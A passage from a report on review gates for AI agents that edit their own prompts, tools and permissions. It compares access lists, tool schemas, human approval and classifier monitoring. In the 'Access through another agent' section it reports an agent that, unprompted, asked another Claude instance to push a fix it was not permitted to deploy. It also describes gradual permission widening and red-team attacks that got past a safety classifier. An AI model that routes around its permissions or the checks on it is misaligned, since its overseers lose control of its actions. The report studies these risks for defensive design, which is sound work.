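The way coding agents receive text makes the effect plausible. Xu and Wu explain that Claude Code places the project's instruction file in a message to the model and introduces it as instructions the model must follow. Code reaches the model only as tool output, when the agent opens a file. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output so that text hidden in a web page or file cannot take control of the agent. A reviewing agent that loads a proposed AGENTS.md at startup therefore gives it more weight than the code that might contradict it.

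Suppose the support agent proposes a new rule to keep every answer under 50 words. The rule may work well for customer emails, but a reviewer that loaded it as an instruction would have little room to explain an objection, and the operator might take the short review to mean that nothing was wrong.

The obvious remedy is to take the reviewer's instructions from the approved version and show the reviewer the proposed version only as text to examine. GitHub Copilot's code reviews used to follow the instructions in the base branch, the approved version that a pull request would change. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot would instead read them from the head branch, which contains the proposed changes. The new rule covers AGENTS.md, and Copilot now also reads CLAUDE.md. This lets a team try out new instructions before adopting them, but it is the wrong setting for a review gate,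 because an agent that proposes new instructions would also be writing the instructions its reviewer follows.

A gate avoids this if the author agent cannot change the reviewer's prompt. The reviewer should then read the proposed prompt through a file-reading tool, with the text clearly marked as material under review. Nobody has measured how much this would improve detection. The proposed text could still sway the reviewer, and even a reviewer with the right instructions may be unable to determine whether a rule is needed.

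### Reviewing an agent's edits to its own prompt

An agent should submit edits to its own system prompt separately from its code. In 949 pull requests, reviewers commented on other files but not on the instruction file, which suggests that prose is easy to overlook in a larger change. The study did not compare these with instruction edits submitted alone, so the larger change may not be the cause, but separating the two takes little effort. The support agent's new tool should take effect before its prompt edit. Otherwise, the agent would stop asking for order numbers without having another way to find orders.

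A review gate can automatically check some factual claims in instruction files. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) ran instruction files through an existing program that finds outdated references in documentation. In 23.0% of 356 repositories, the program flagged names of functions, files or other items as having disappeared from the code. One author inspected 50 of the flagged references and found that 32 were in fact outdated. A check like this can run on every change, but a person or model has to sort out the false alarms.

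Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in instruction files. Their program could not find 5.3% of the paths, but a review of a sample suggested that only about 2.2% of all mentions were real errors. Most such mentions are therefore accurate, and ordinary code can find many of the errors with little effort.

Ghimire and Damian also looked for rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts, and these were harder to check than locations. They found 357 sentences containing such a rule but could turn only 176 into automatic checks. Those sentences yielded 184 separate rules, and the checks flagged 51 as already broken when written. They read the code and confirmed 33 of the 51. Many of the false alarms arose because a model had mistranslated the sentence into a checkable form.

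The 33 confirmed cases also show that an automatic check can detect when code breaks a rule, but not whether the code or the rule is wrong. Such rules often describe how a team wants its program to be organised, and the team may not have finished reorganising it. If an agent changed the rule to match the code, it would delete the team's goal.

An operator can also test what a new rule does. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied revisions to skill files, which hold instructions for particular kinds of task. For each added rule that named something checkable, such as a command, a model wrote a user request that needed the rule but did not mention it. Other models then answered the request with the old file and with the new one. Adding the rule raised the share of answers that complied with it by an average of 41 percentage points across 16 models. When agents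 carried out whole tasks in a sandbox, correct results rose by about 10 points.

Measuring how often an agent complies with a prose rule partly tests the rule. It can show that the rule has no effect, and replaying older cases can show that the rule damages something else. But the test would not show that a shop doesn't want a rule to grant every refund immediately, because compliance with that rule would also be high.

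Statements in a prompt can also become false without anyone editing them. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a large project in which outdated documents misled coding agents at least twice. The project's developers wrote a program that warns the agent when code has changed but the document describing it has not. A gate could use the same warning to send an old instruction back for review.

A person should decide whether a rule should exist, at least where the rule affects customers, money or the agent's own limits. A trusted model can help by finding out who added the rule, when and why, and by showing what the agent does with and without it. In the support agent's case, the person needs to know why the agent was told to ask for an order number. If the instruction helped keep strangers out of customers' orders, it should stay until the new tool has some other way to confirm who is writing.

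## Can review detect a change that widens what the agent can do?

Before approving the support agent's new tool, a person needs to know what it will newly allow the agent to do. Software can answer much of this question more reliably than a reader can, by comparing lists of the agent's access before and after the change. Browsers, cloud services and programming tools already have checks like this. The evidence is indirect, because it comes mostly from those checks and from updates that human developers made to agents' tools. None of it measures how often a gate catches an agent widening its own access.

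### Five ways an agent can gain access

A permission escalation is a change that widens what the agent is authorised to do. A capability escalation widens what the agent can do in practice, whether or not its listed permissions change. Either can happen in several ways, and the table gives a harmless example of each.

| How access widens | Example for the support agent | Why a reader might miss it |
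|---|---|---|
| A new permission | The agent's settings now let it read delivery dates from a courier's website | The new line may be one of hundreds in the diff |
| A tool that does more than its name suggests | A tool called "track parcel" can also book a new delivery time | The permission mentions only the tool's name |
| A loosened check | The agent can refund €40 without asking a member of staff, up from €20 | The agent has no new tool, only a different number |
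| Access through another agent | The agent can now message the stock agent, which orders goods from suppliers | The support agent has no permission to order anything |
| Gradual widening | Each month the agent gains access to one more folder of help articles | Each change is small |

An agent often needs more access to do its job better, so the purpose of review is to make sure that someone notices the added access and decides whether to allow it.

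Two of the pull requests in Yang and colleagues' study of instruction files contain permissions that were broader than they looked. In Keycloak, a program that manages logins, a file of agent permissions allowed a shell tool with an option called -exec, which runs other commands. A maintainer warned that this option could be "leveraged by a prompt injection", meaning instructions that an outsider plants in material the agent reads. A change to Langfuse's Python software allowed an agent to use every "cat" command, which prints the contents of a file. A reviewer pointed out that the agent might print a file called .env, where programmers often keep passwords, and send the contents to the language model.

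In both cases, a person objected because they knew everything the tool could do, not just its normal uses. The AI reviewers in that study missed nearly all the security concerns that people raised. A narrower rule would also have made the second review easier. If the agent could print only the files in one named folder, the reviewer would have had to check only that folder.

### Computing what a change adds

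To compare access, the gate makes one list for the running version of the agent and another for the frozen proposal. Each entry combines a tool, an operation, the resource or network destination it affects, and any condition, such as a spending limit or a person's approval. If A is the set of entries for the running version and B is the set for the proposal, the additions are the set difference:

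B \ A = {x : x is in B and x is not in A}

If this set contains anything, the gate sends the change to a person. The support agent's old list includes reading one order when given its number. The new list also includes reading all of a customer's orders when given an email address. The set contains only that new entry, so the person can consider it without searching the diff for it.

Each entry in a list of the agent's permissions has to record both an operation and the resource it applies to. Separate lists of tools, resources and operations would miss new combinations. Suppose an agent can read customer records and write help pages, and a change lets it write customer records too. "Write" and "customer records" were both on the old lists, so comparing the lists would show nothing new.

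The list must also account for restrictions. If an agent can visit any website except those on a blocked list, deleting a site from that list gives the agent access to it. A reader sees only a deletion, but the site appears in the set difference because the agent couldn't reach it before. Raising the refund limit also adds an entry, for issuing refunds between €20 and €40 without approval.

Some permissions cover a whole range of resources, so the gate has to compare what permissions allow, not how they are written. For example, an agent with access to every page on a website gains nothing from a second permission for one of those pages. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, has a check that makes this comparison for access policies, the rules that determine who can use which resources. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) explains that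 the check uses mathematical proof to detect when a new policy is more permissive than the previous one. A security team can then approve conforming policies automatically and inspect the rest. According to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*, the team can choose which policy to compare the new one against.

Comparing permissions with a program suits this task better than reading the diff because the question has an exact answer. AI reviewers found fewer bugs in large diffs on CRBugBench, but a program finds every addition to a list of permissions, however much else has changed. Neither the agent's description of the change nor a weakness in the reviewing model affects the result. However, the program can't judge whether the agent should have the new access.

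Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, tested a comparison of this kind on descriptions of 13 open-source agents. Each description lists the agent's tools, permissions, memory, credentials, approval requirements, logs and links to other agents. The researchers made 33 changes to these descriptions, such as adding a tool, removing an approval requirement or turning off logging. Their program found all 33 and correctly identified their types. This is unsurprising, because every change was to an item that the program compares. As Dutta and Moharir acknowledge, the method depends on accurate descriptions. A gate should therefore build the description from the agent's code and settings rather than accept one that the agent has written.

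Even an accurate list can miss a loosened check if the check exists only in a prompt. Deleting the support agent's instruction to ask for an order number adds no tool or destination, so comparing the lists from before and after the edit shows no difference, even if the instruction was protecting customers' orders. If the order system itself required a matching number before showing an order, removing that requirement would appear as a changed condition. Operators can make the comparison more useful by moving important limits out of prompts and into code.

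### Browser extensions

Browsers have applied this idea for years to extensions, small programs that add features to the browser. Each extension declares the permissions it needs, including the websites it can read or change. If an update asks for more permissions than the user has granted, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts them (Chromium, *Extension Permissions*). Firefox asks before it installs the update and keeps the previous version in use if the user refuses (Mozilla, *Requesting the right permissions*). Firefox's approach is a better model for a review gate, which should also leave the old version running.

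A gate should compute the difference even when the author is honest, because an honest author can miss a change. Idrees (2025), in *My extension is getting disabled when I do an update*, reported that a small bug fix had disabled his extension and said that it had asked for no new permissions. A member of Chrome's staff replied that the release had added a new host, "localhost:3000", which the comparison had found and Idrees had overlooked. This is an address on the user's own computer that developers often use for testing, so it was probably left in by accident.

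Chrome doesn't ask users to approve every permission an extension adds. Some permissions, such as one for storing data, produce no warning because Chromium considers them relatively harmless. Others produce none because a permission the user has already granted covers them. For example, an extension that can read the user's whole browsing history can already work out the most visited sites. Users are more likely to read each warning if they see fewer of them. But someone has to decide in advance which permissions are harmless, and in a review gate the agent must not make that decision.

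### Capabilities in code

An agent's code can gain new capabilities while its permissions stay the same. This often happens through a dependency, which is code by someone else that a program uses. Google (2023) introduced the tool Capslock to find such capabilities in packages (units of reusable code) written in the Go programming language. Because reading every line of a package and all its dependencies would be an immense task, Capslock follows the chain of function calls from a package to the parts of Go's standard library that can do something privileged, such as reading files, using the network or starting another program. Google's *capslock* (2025) includes a command that lists the capabilities added between two versions of a repository.

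A person can use these lists to find the code most worth reading. Capslock's *Know what your dependencies can do* describes malicious code from a 2022 attack on a software package. A small start-up function in that code could run other programs, use files and contact the network. A person reading the function would notice this immediately, but might never reach it among the thousands of lines in a dependency.

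git-pkgs' *capcheck* (2026) turns Capslock's analysis into a simple gate. Developers save a list of their program's capabilities, and the automatic build fails if a later version has a capability that isn't on the list. In the documentation's example, a program that resizes pictures gains the ability to start other programs. The tool prints the chain of calls responsible, and the developers must either remove the cause or run a command that accepts the new list.

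An operator would have to change two things before using capcheck to review an agent. The saved list is in the same repository as the code, where the agent might be able to edit it. The default settings also ignore file and network access, because most programs use both and would set off frequent alarms. These may be the most important capabilities to watch in an agent.

Few updates raise an alarm when the categories are this broad. McClintock and Dethridge report in *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev* that less than 2% of updates to Go packages introduced a new capability. A person could check all of those. The rate for self-modifying agents could be much higher, because adding tools is one of the main ways they improve. Broad categories also hide important differences. If a program that already uses the network goes from contacting one host to contacting a hundred, Capslock's list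 of its capabilities stays the same.

### Changes to an agent's tools

The most relevant evidence about agents comes from tools from outside developers. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) studies tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to other software. A program called an MCP server gives the agent each tool's name, description and schema, which defines the inputs the tool accepts. A user approves a tool once, but its developers may release a new version every few days.

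A tool from a server called Desktop Commander runs commands on a computer. Version 0.1.34 accepted only a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. All the old inputs still worked, so a compatibility test would have found no problem. But a user might have written a command policy with one shell in mind, and that policy would no longer determine what could run.

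Ameur and colleagues compare the inputs that two versions of a tool accept. If V is the set of combinations of input values that the approved version can act on, including default values, and W is the same set for the new version, the update can take effect without a question only if

W ⊆ V

The program checks that the new version of a tool accepts no input that the approved version didn't. In set terms, the inputs the new version accepts, W, must be contained in those the approved version accepts, V, so that the set difference W \ V is empty. If the program can't establish this, it suspends the tool and asks the user.

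The researchers applied this test to 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers. They found 580 changes to a tool's schema that kept every old input valid, and 412 of these (71%) also widened what the tool accepted. Many of the additions were minor, such as a new way to limit the number of search results. But at least 76 concerned an input that affects what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. These were concentrated in a few servers, so the figures don't show how common such changes are elsewhere.

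The team also examined eight products that connect agents to tools or check those tools. Six did not ask for approval again when an approved tool's schema widened. The team could not determine what the other two did.

The next table shows, for each rule, how many questions it would have produced for tools already in use and how many of the 412 widening changes it would have let through.

| When the user is asked again | Questions | Widening changes accepted silently |
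|---|---|---|
| Anything in the tool's definition changes, including its description | 2,004 | 0 |
| The schema changes | 1,197 | 0 |
| The new schema may accept something the approved one didn't | 645 | 0 |
| Some old inputs may no longer work | 617 | 412 |

Asking only about possible widening therefore needed about half as many questions as asking about every schema change, and hardly more than a compatibility rule, which accepted all 412. But it can miss a change in a tool's behaviour if the release leaves the schema the same or makes it narrower. Asking about every change to the definition would at least prompt someone to look at a release whose description had changed.

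Ameur and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of questions by guessing from an input's name whether it was powerful. This method would have cut the questions to 413, but a quarter of the inputs it flagged were not powerful, and it found at most 60% of the powerful inputs. This is further evidence that names are a poor guide to what a tool can do. A gate should treat every new input as important unless someone has classified it.

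### What static analysis cannot resolve

Capslock and the schema comparison are both forms of static analysis, which examines a program without running it and so can report abilities that the program never uses. Google's *Caveats* gives the example of a function that reads a file only when a setting is on. Capslock reports that every program calling this function can read files, even one that always leaves the setting off. In a review gate, a person would have to check these false reports.

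Static analysis also can't follow some code at all. Google's Capslock cannot determine what another program will do once the code starts it, and it cannot analyse parts written in C or some uses of reflection, where a program creates new types of object as it runs. Capslock reports each of these obstacles as a capability of its own. A review gate should do the same and refer the unknown capability to a person.

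This problem is worse for agents than for ordinary programs, because the language model writes many of the commands while the agent works. Static analysis of a shell tool can show only that the agent can run commands. The agent can also gain abilities during a task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a coding agent that installs a package gains every action the package can perform. The agent can then do things it could not do when it was approved.

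Running the new version reveals some behavior that reading the code can't. Alpha-Omega, a software-security project at the Linux Foundation, describes an experimental tool for the programming language Rust that combines static analysis with observation of the running program. But observation won't reveal an ability that the test didn't trigger.

A more dependable solution is to have a sandbox enforce the limits and to compare the sandbox's settings before and after a change. If the sandbox blocks every host that isn't on a fixed list, the gate can read that list to learn which hosts the agent can contact directly, whatever commands the model writes. Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, says that Anthropic's coding agents run on remote machines that limit outgoing connections in this way. Anthropic does this to contain an agent that has read malicious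 instructions, but a review gate could use the same list to make an exact comparison.

Comparing access can't show whether the agent will use its access well. The support agent's faulty retry loop uses the same refund tool and payment service as before, so the gate would detect it only if the list also recorded how many times the agent could attempt a payment. The gate also can't detect a change inside a service that someone else runs. In staged tests, Ameur and colleagues changed what a tool did without changing its schema, and none of the rules they tried detected it.

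### Ten changes that each add one host

An agent's access can widen through a series of approved changes, just as its quality can decline. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls this "selection-induced boundary drift". The remedy is to compare each proposal with the approved baseline as well as with the version now running.

Suppose the support agent starts with access to the shop's own systems and no outside hosts. It then proposes ten changes, each adding the website of one courier so that it can track parcels. Let V₀ be the approved baseline, Vₖ the agent's access after k changes, and hₖ the host that change k adds. Then

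Vₖ = V₀ ∪ {h₁, h₂, …, hₖ}

Vₖ \ Vₖ₋₁ = {hₖ}

Vₖ \ V₀ = {h₁, h₂, …, hₖ}

A person who compares the tenth change with the previous version sees one added host, a courier's website that looks as reasonable as the nine before it. Comparing the change with the baseline shows that the agent will be sending customers' parcel numbers and postcodes to ten outside companies. The reviewer may then prefer one tracking service that covers them all.

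This works only if the baseline stays where it is when someone approves a single change. If each approval moved the baseline, the two comparisons would always give the same result. Chrome's check has this weakness because it compares an update with everything the user has granted so far, and that set grows each time the user accepts an addition. If ten updates each needed access to one more website, Chrome would compare the tenth with a set that already contained the first nine websites. A gate should move the baseline only after someone has assessed the agent as a whole, which it could require after, say, every five additions.

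Comparing each change with the previous version is still useful because it identifies which change added a host and catches temporary access. If the third change adds a courier and the fifth removes it, a comparison with the baseline after the fifth won't show the courier, although the agent may have sent data to it in the meantime.

The number of additions is a poor measure of risk. If the agent can already read customers' records, letting it connect to one new host may be riskier than letting it read ten more folders of help articles, because it could then send those records outside the company. The person reviewing the change therefore needs to see the additions alongside the agent's existing access.

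*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes a stricter limit: the user sets a ceiling on the agent's authority that nothing can raise while the agent is running. Below that ceiling, the agent can give up authority freely but must provide evidence to gain more. For the support agent, a ceiling of three outside hosts would block the fourth courier even if a reviewer thought that courier was reasonable.

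### Access through another agent

An incident at Anthropic shows how an agent can do more than its permissions suggest. Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, describes an agent that looks for the cause of faults in Anthropic's software, writes a report and sometimes writes code to fix them. It was allowed to create documents, post in company channels and read the logs of the live systems, but not to deploy a fix.

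After Anthropic upgraded the agent's model, the agent messaged another copy of Claude on Slack that could write code and asked it to push the fix. Nobody had told the agent to do this. A human review gate stopped the request, as intended.

Clinton concludes that a company should draw the boundary "around access and actions, not around a model's instructions" or the company's beliefs about what the model can do. An agent's access also has to include the other agents it can reach. This is one company's account of one incident, and the agent had not modified itself. Even so, it is a clear case of an agent gaining a capability without gaining a permission, because the upgraded model found a use for a permission the agent already had.

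A gate can add this kind of access to its list. Let P(a) be the entries for what agent a can do directly, and N(a) the agents that it can send requests to. The agent's full reach is

R(a) = P(a) ∪ R(b₁) ∪ R(b₂) ∪ …

where b₁, b₂ and so on are the agents in N(a). If the support agent can message the stock agent, its reach includes ordering goods from suppliers. If the stock agent needs a person's approval for each order, the entry should include that condition. The result is an upper limit, since the stock agent may refuse a request, but it shows that one new messaging link can add many actions at once. It also shows that the support agent's reach can grow when the stock agent gets a new tool, even if nobody has changed the support agent.

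Comparing the lists before and after the upgrade would still not have revealed the problem at Anthropic. As far as Clinton's account shows, the agent could already post in Slack and the other copy of Claude could already write code, so the comparison would have shown nothing new. A comparison finds only what a change adds, so it misses access that was too broad from the start. Someone has to find that access when they assess the baseline, by working out the agent's full reach and asking whether it needs each entry. The review gate caught the request because it applied to pushing code, whichever agent had asked for the push.

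## What does a person at the gate add?

The gate sends some questions to a person because the answers depend on what the shop wants, such as whether the support agent may give couriers its customers' postcodes. But people take longer than programs and may approve a change without reading it. The most direct evidence of what a person adds comes from a trading agent that revised its own trading rules, first with human approval and then without it. Most evidence on whether people read what they approve concerns single commands, so it applies only indirectly to agents that change themselves.

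### A trading agent that revises its own rules

*AllPath* describes the agent, which began trading in August 2026 at real market prices but with simulated money. It keeps each trading strategy in a file with four parts. The thesis explains why the agent holds a stock, and the rules give the conditions for buying and selling it. The authorisation sets whether a rule's orders need the operator's approval, and the status sets whether the strategy is active. Every 15 to 60 minutes during market hours, an ordinary program compares the rules of every active strategy with current prices and acts on any rule whose conditions are met.

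After the market closes, a language model reviews the day. It can read prices, trades and past reports, but it has no tool for placing orders or editing strategy files. To change a strategy, it has to propose a revision. Three deterministic checks then decide whether the revision can take effect:

- The live file must be identical, byte for byte, to the version from which the agent wrote the revision.
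- The version number must be higher than before.
- The revision may change only the thesis and the rules, never the authorisation or the status.

The third check prevents permission escalation without anyone having to judge the revision. The agent can propose selling a stock after a smaller fall in its price, but it can't let a strategy trade without asking first. It also can't deactivate a strategy, since the program would then stop watching for the price at which it should sell. An operator could protect the support agent's refund limit in the same way, by keeping it in a field that no self-modification can change.

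### With and without a human gate

The operator ran the nightly revisions under two policies, one after the other.

| | 11–27 August | 27 August–2 October |
|---|---|---|
| Approval needed | Code checks, then the operator | Code checks only |
| Revisions proposed | 6 | 56 |
| Code checks refused | 0 | 0 |
| Operator refused | 2 | The operator had no vote |
| Time from proposal to outcome | Median of 8.8 hours | About two minutes |

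Both revisions that the operator refused came after semiconductor stocks had risen above the prices at which the strategies would buy more. The agent proposed buying closer to the current price. The operator believed that the industry moves in cycles and that prices would return to the planned levels, and so thought the right response was to wait.

There was nothing for the code checks to catch, and a more skilled code reviewer would not have helped, because the agent and the operator disagreed about the market. *AllPath* doesn't report the account's returns, so it doesn't show who was right. The operator also didn't write down the reason for the vetoes until 12 September, more than two weeks after the second one. A veto like this has value even if the operator was wrong, since the operator is entitled to decide how the account trades, but it can't count towards a detection rate.

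One of the four approved revisions did fix a fault. A strategy for Nvidia shares was supposed to stop buying once the holding reached 12% of the account. Its rules gave the limit as 12, but the program measured holdings as fractions, in which 12% is 0.12. No holding could reach 12, so the limit had no effect. The agent noticed this on its first night of review, and the operator approved its correction as proposed.

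In the second period, the 56 revisions affected 20 strategies and added 19 rules. Of the changes to the price at which a strategy sells, five let a stock fall further before selling and four let it fall less. The main safeguard was a circuit breaker that would have restored human approval if the account had lost more than a set share of its value. It never triggered, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

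The operator later removed 11 of the 19 added rules, after a median of eight days. Human review therefore continued, but after the rules had taken effect. The 11 removals overstate the disagreement because they represent at most eight separate decisions. The agent added the same kind of exit rule to four strategies on 31 August, and the operator removed all four on 8 September. *AllPath* also cautions that a removal doesn't prove a rule was wrong, because the operator may have been reorganising the strategy.

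If some of those rules were mistakes, a person reviewing them might have kept them out, with a delay of a few hours. The reviewer might also have let them through, since some rules look reasonable until someone has watched them for a week. The operator continued to approve revisions that came out of conversations with the agent, and refused only 1 of the 54 that reached a decision. The operator may have refused so few only because many were revisions they had asked for.

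The comparison has other weaknesses. The only operator was the paper's first author, who had no money at risk. The market changed between the two periods, and a second account that joined on 14 September produced 24 of the 56 revisions. The agent was revising strategy files, which are closer to settings than to source code. *AllPath* therefore does not claim that one policy was safer. It does show, in a single case, that a person can refuse changes for reasons that no code check contains.

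### Faults that the operator found by hand

*AllPath* also lists 20 faults from building and running the system. An independent reviewer, instructed to carry out attack scenarios, found 13 of them before the code went live. The paper doesn't specify whether this reviewer was a person or a model. The faults were in the software around the agent, not in the agent's own revisions, so they are evidence about ordinary code review.

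One fault could have made the system execute the same order twice when two requests arrived together. Another could have doubled the nightly review's limit of 12 rounds of tool use, because the count restarted if the agent had to rewrite an unreadable report. The developers say that several of the faults would have stayed hidden if the reviewer had not simulated the failure, which is consistent with the evidence from CRBugBench.

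Six more faults appeared in live operation. Code caught or contained three of them, and the operator found the other three by hand. The most serious was that all four live strategies were marked as drafts for days. The program that watches prices ignores drafts, so none of the rules for limiting losses was working, although every screen showed the strategies as normal. The operator caught this by knowing what the system should have been doing. A review gate could not have caught it, because review at the gate covers only changes and nobody had changed anything.

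The second fault occurred while the nightly revisions were running without human approval. The broker's system responded to some orders with a success message but no order number. The agent's software recorded these orders as submitted, although they did not exist, and so used up five rules that could each act only once. The operator noticed the fault while reading the trading journal. The third fault was an invisible character in a pasted password.

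The operator could also be misled. A screen once showed the time the system submitted an order as the time of the trade, and the operator misunderstood the position for 17 hours. According to the paper's full list, the reviewer had already noticed this mislabelling, but the fix was incomplete. The developers now put a "not monitored" badge on every inactive strategy. When the operator opens a proposed revision, the system recomputes the diff from the current file. For a proposed order, it shows the price that triggered the rule beside the current price. In the developers' demonstration, a rule to buy below $155 triggers at $154.62, but the price is $164.15 by the time the operator looks. Without the current price, the operator might approve a purchase that no longer makes sense.

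### Do people read what they approve?

AllPath's operator had built the system and had six nightly revisions to consider in two and a half weeks. Many people who approve an agent's actions get far more requests and know much less about the system. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs commands or edits files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

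According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. A test of how carefully people review would need to include requests that a careful person would refuse.

Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) replaces the person.

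The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier had allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
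| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These figures also give an estimate of how much a person would have added to the classifier. Of the 116 commands the classifier missed, people stopped 6, or about 5%. If either the classifier or a person could block a command, the detection rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People did worse on the commands the classifier missed than on the ones it caught, so the two tended to miss the same commands.

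The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session. If it didn't, some of the decline could be because testers who click quickly get through more requests.

Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but the test has limits. The testers were not risking their own files, and people may take more care at work. Anthropic sells the product, so it had a reason to want this result. The post also omits the classifier's false-alarm rate, and the 89% is hard to interpret without it. The nearest figure comes from one customer, Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a block, though some of those blocks were presumably correct.

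Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use by having a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from users who allow such analysis, and Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

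This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 automatic ones. Serious harm would then have occurred in about 6 manual sessions and 7 automatic ones, despite the lower percentage for auto mode. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

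### Independent evidence and objections

Smaller studies by other researchers also suggest that many people don't read these requests. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) questioned 16 users of AI agents before testing a new permission system. Only 3 said they read the requests carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request had not made the effect of the command clear. For example, a request to run a setup script can look routine whatever the script contains.

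Fatigue can lead people to turn off review altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either turned off permission requests or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off. Comparing a classifier with an attentive person would therefore not reflect what many users actually did.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. The programmer Simon Willison had objected to the idea in March, before these results came out. He was unconvinced by AI-based protection against malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, because a model's decisions are not deterministic. He wanted agents to run by default in a sandbox with fixed rules that limit their access to files and the network. He also pointed out that the standard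 settings let the agent install a project's listed dependencies without a check, although those packages might be compromised.

This objection still applies after the later test. Detecting 89% of a fixed set of commands is reassuring about accidents, but an attacker can keep looking for one that the classifier misses. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with attacks designed to defeat it, it missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites another benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some escalations when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous.

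But Willison's objection applies at least as strongly to tired people, and a sandbox limits the damage whether a person or a model makes the mistake. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) quoted an Anthropic employee as saying that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Anthropic was more cautious in its own announcement, where it acknowledged that the classifier doesn't remove all risk and still recommended that people check high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

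### Reading a command and reading a diff

The 13.6% figure is probably a poor guide to how people would review changes to an agent's scaffold. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to perform a single action, but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. This gap suggests that people engage more with plans than with commands, although rejecting a plan may just mean that the user prefers another approach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval requests in current products contain a one-line raw command, whereas plans and previews of file edits give the user much more information. This may help explain the gap.

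How carefully a person reviews changes also depends on the number of requests. Claude Code's manual mode can require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Hope, the agent that edits its own code under Ouroboros, sent about nine changes a day to its reviewing models. A person could read nine diffs a day with some care, although their attention might still fade over several months.

An experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much depends on what the person sees, though it concerned an agent's actions rather than changes to its scaffold. In one example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies individual invoices into a report and later asks permission to send that report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so the request seems harmless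 to anyone who doesn't know what the report contains.

Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half unsafe. The first version had only a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also included the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and showed their combined effect, for instance that the attachment came from individual invoices. It did not show whether the action was allowed.

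| Approval screen | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Youden's J | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 0.37 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 0.47 | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 0.55 | 38.6 s |
| Linked steps and combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 0.62 | 33.2 s |

Even with the short description, the volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, about three times the rate in Anthropic's test. The tasks were different, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. The volunteers also had nothing to do except judge 12 requests, and soon had reason to expect that many were bad. At a working gate, bad changes may be rare, and a person who expects nothing to be wrong will probably look less closely. The experiment gives an idea of what people can do when they pay attention, which Anthropic's test suggests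 they seldom do.

Most of the improvement came from giving volunteers more information, though they took longer and raised a few more false alarms. It is uncertain whether organising that information helped further. After adjustment for differences between the volunteers and the scenarios, the fourth screen lowered approvals of unsafe requests by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Where the danger depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the full log and 7 of 30 with the fourth screen.

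For the support agent, a short description might be "Add a tool that finds orders by email address." A statement of the effect would be "Anyone who writes to the shop and gives a customer's email address may be able to get a list of that customer's orders." A person could judge this statement without reading any code, but someone or something has to write it correctly. The statements were always right in the volunteers' experiment. When Hossain and colleagues tested the software that would have to detect such effects, it found 89.2% of 120 violations. A person who had come to rely on the statements might approve the violations it missed more readily than someone who had to read the log.

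### What makes a human gate effective

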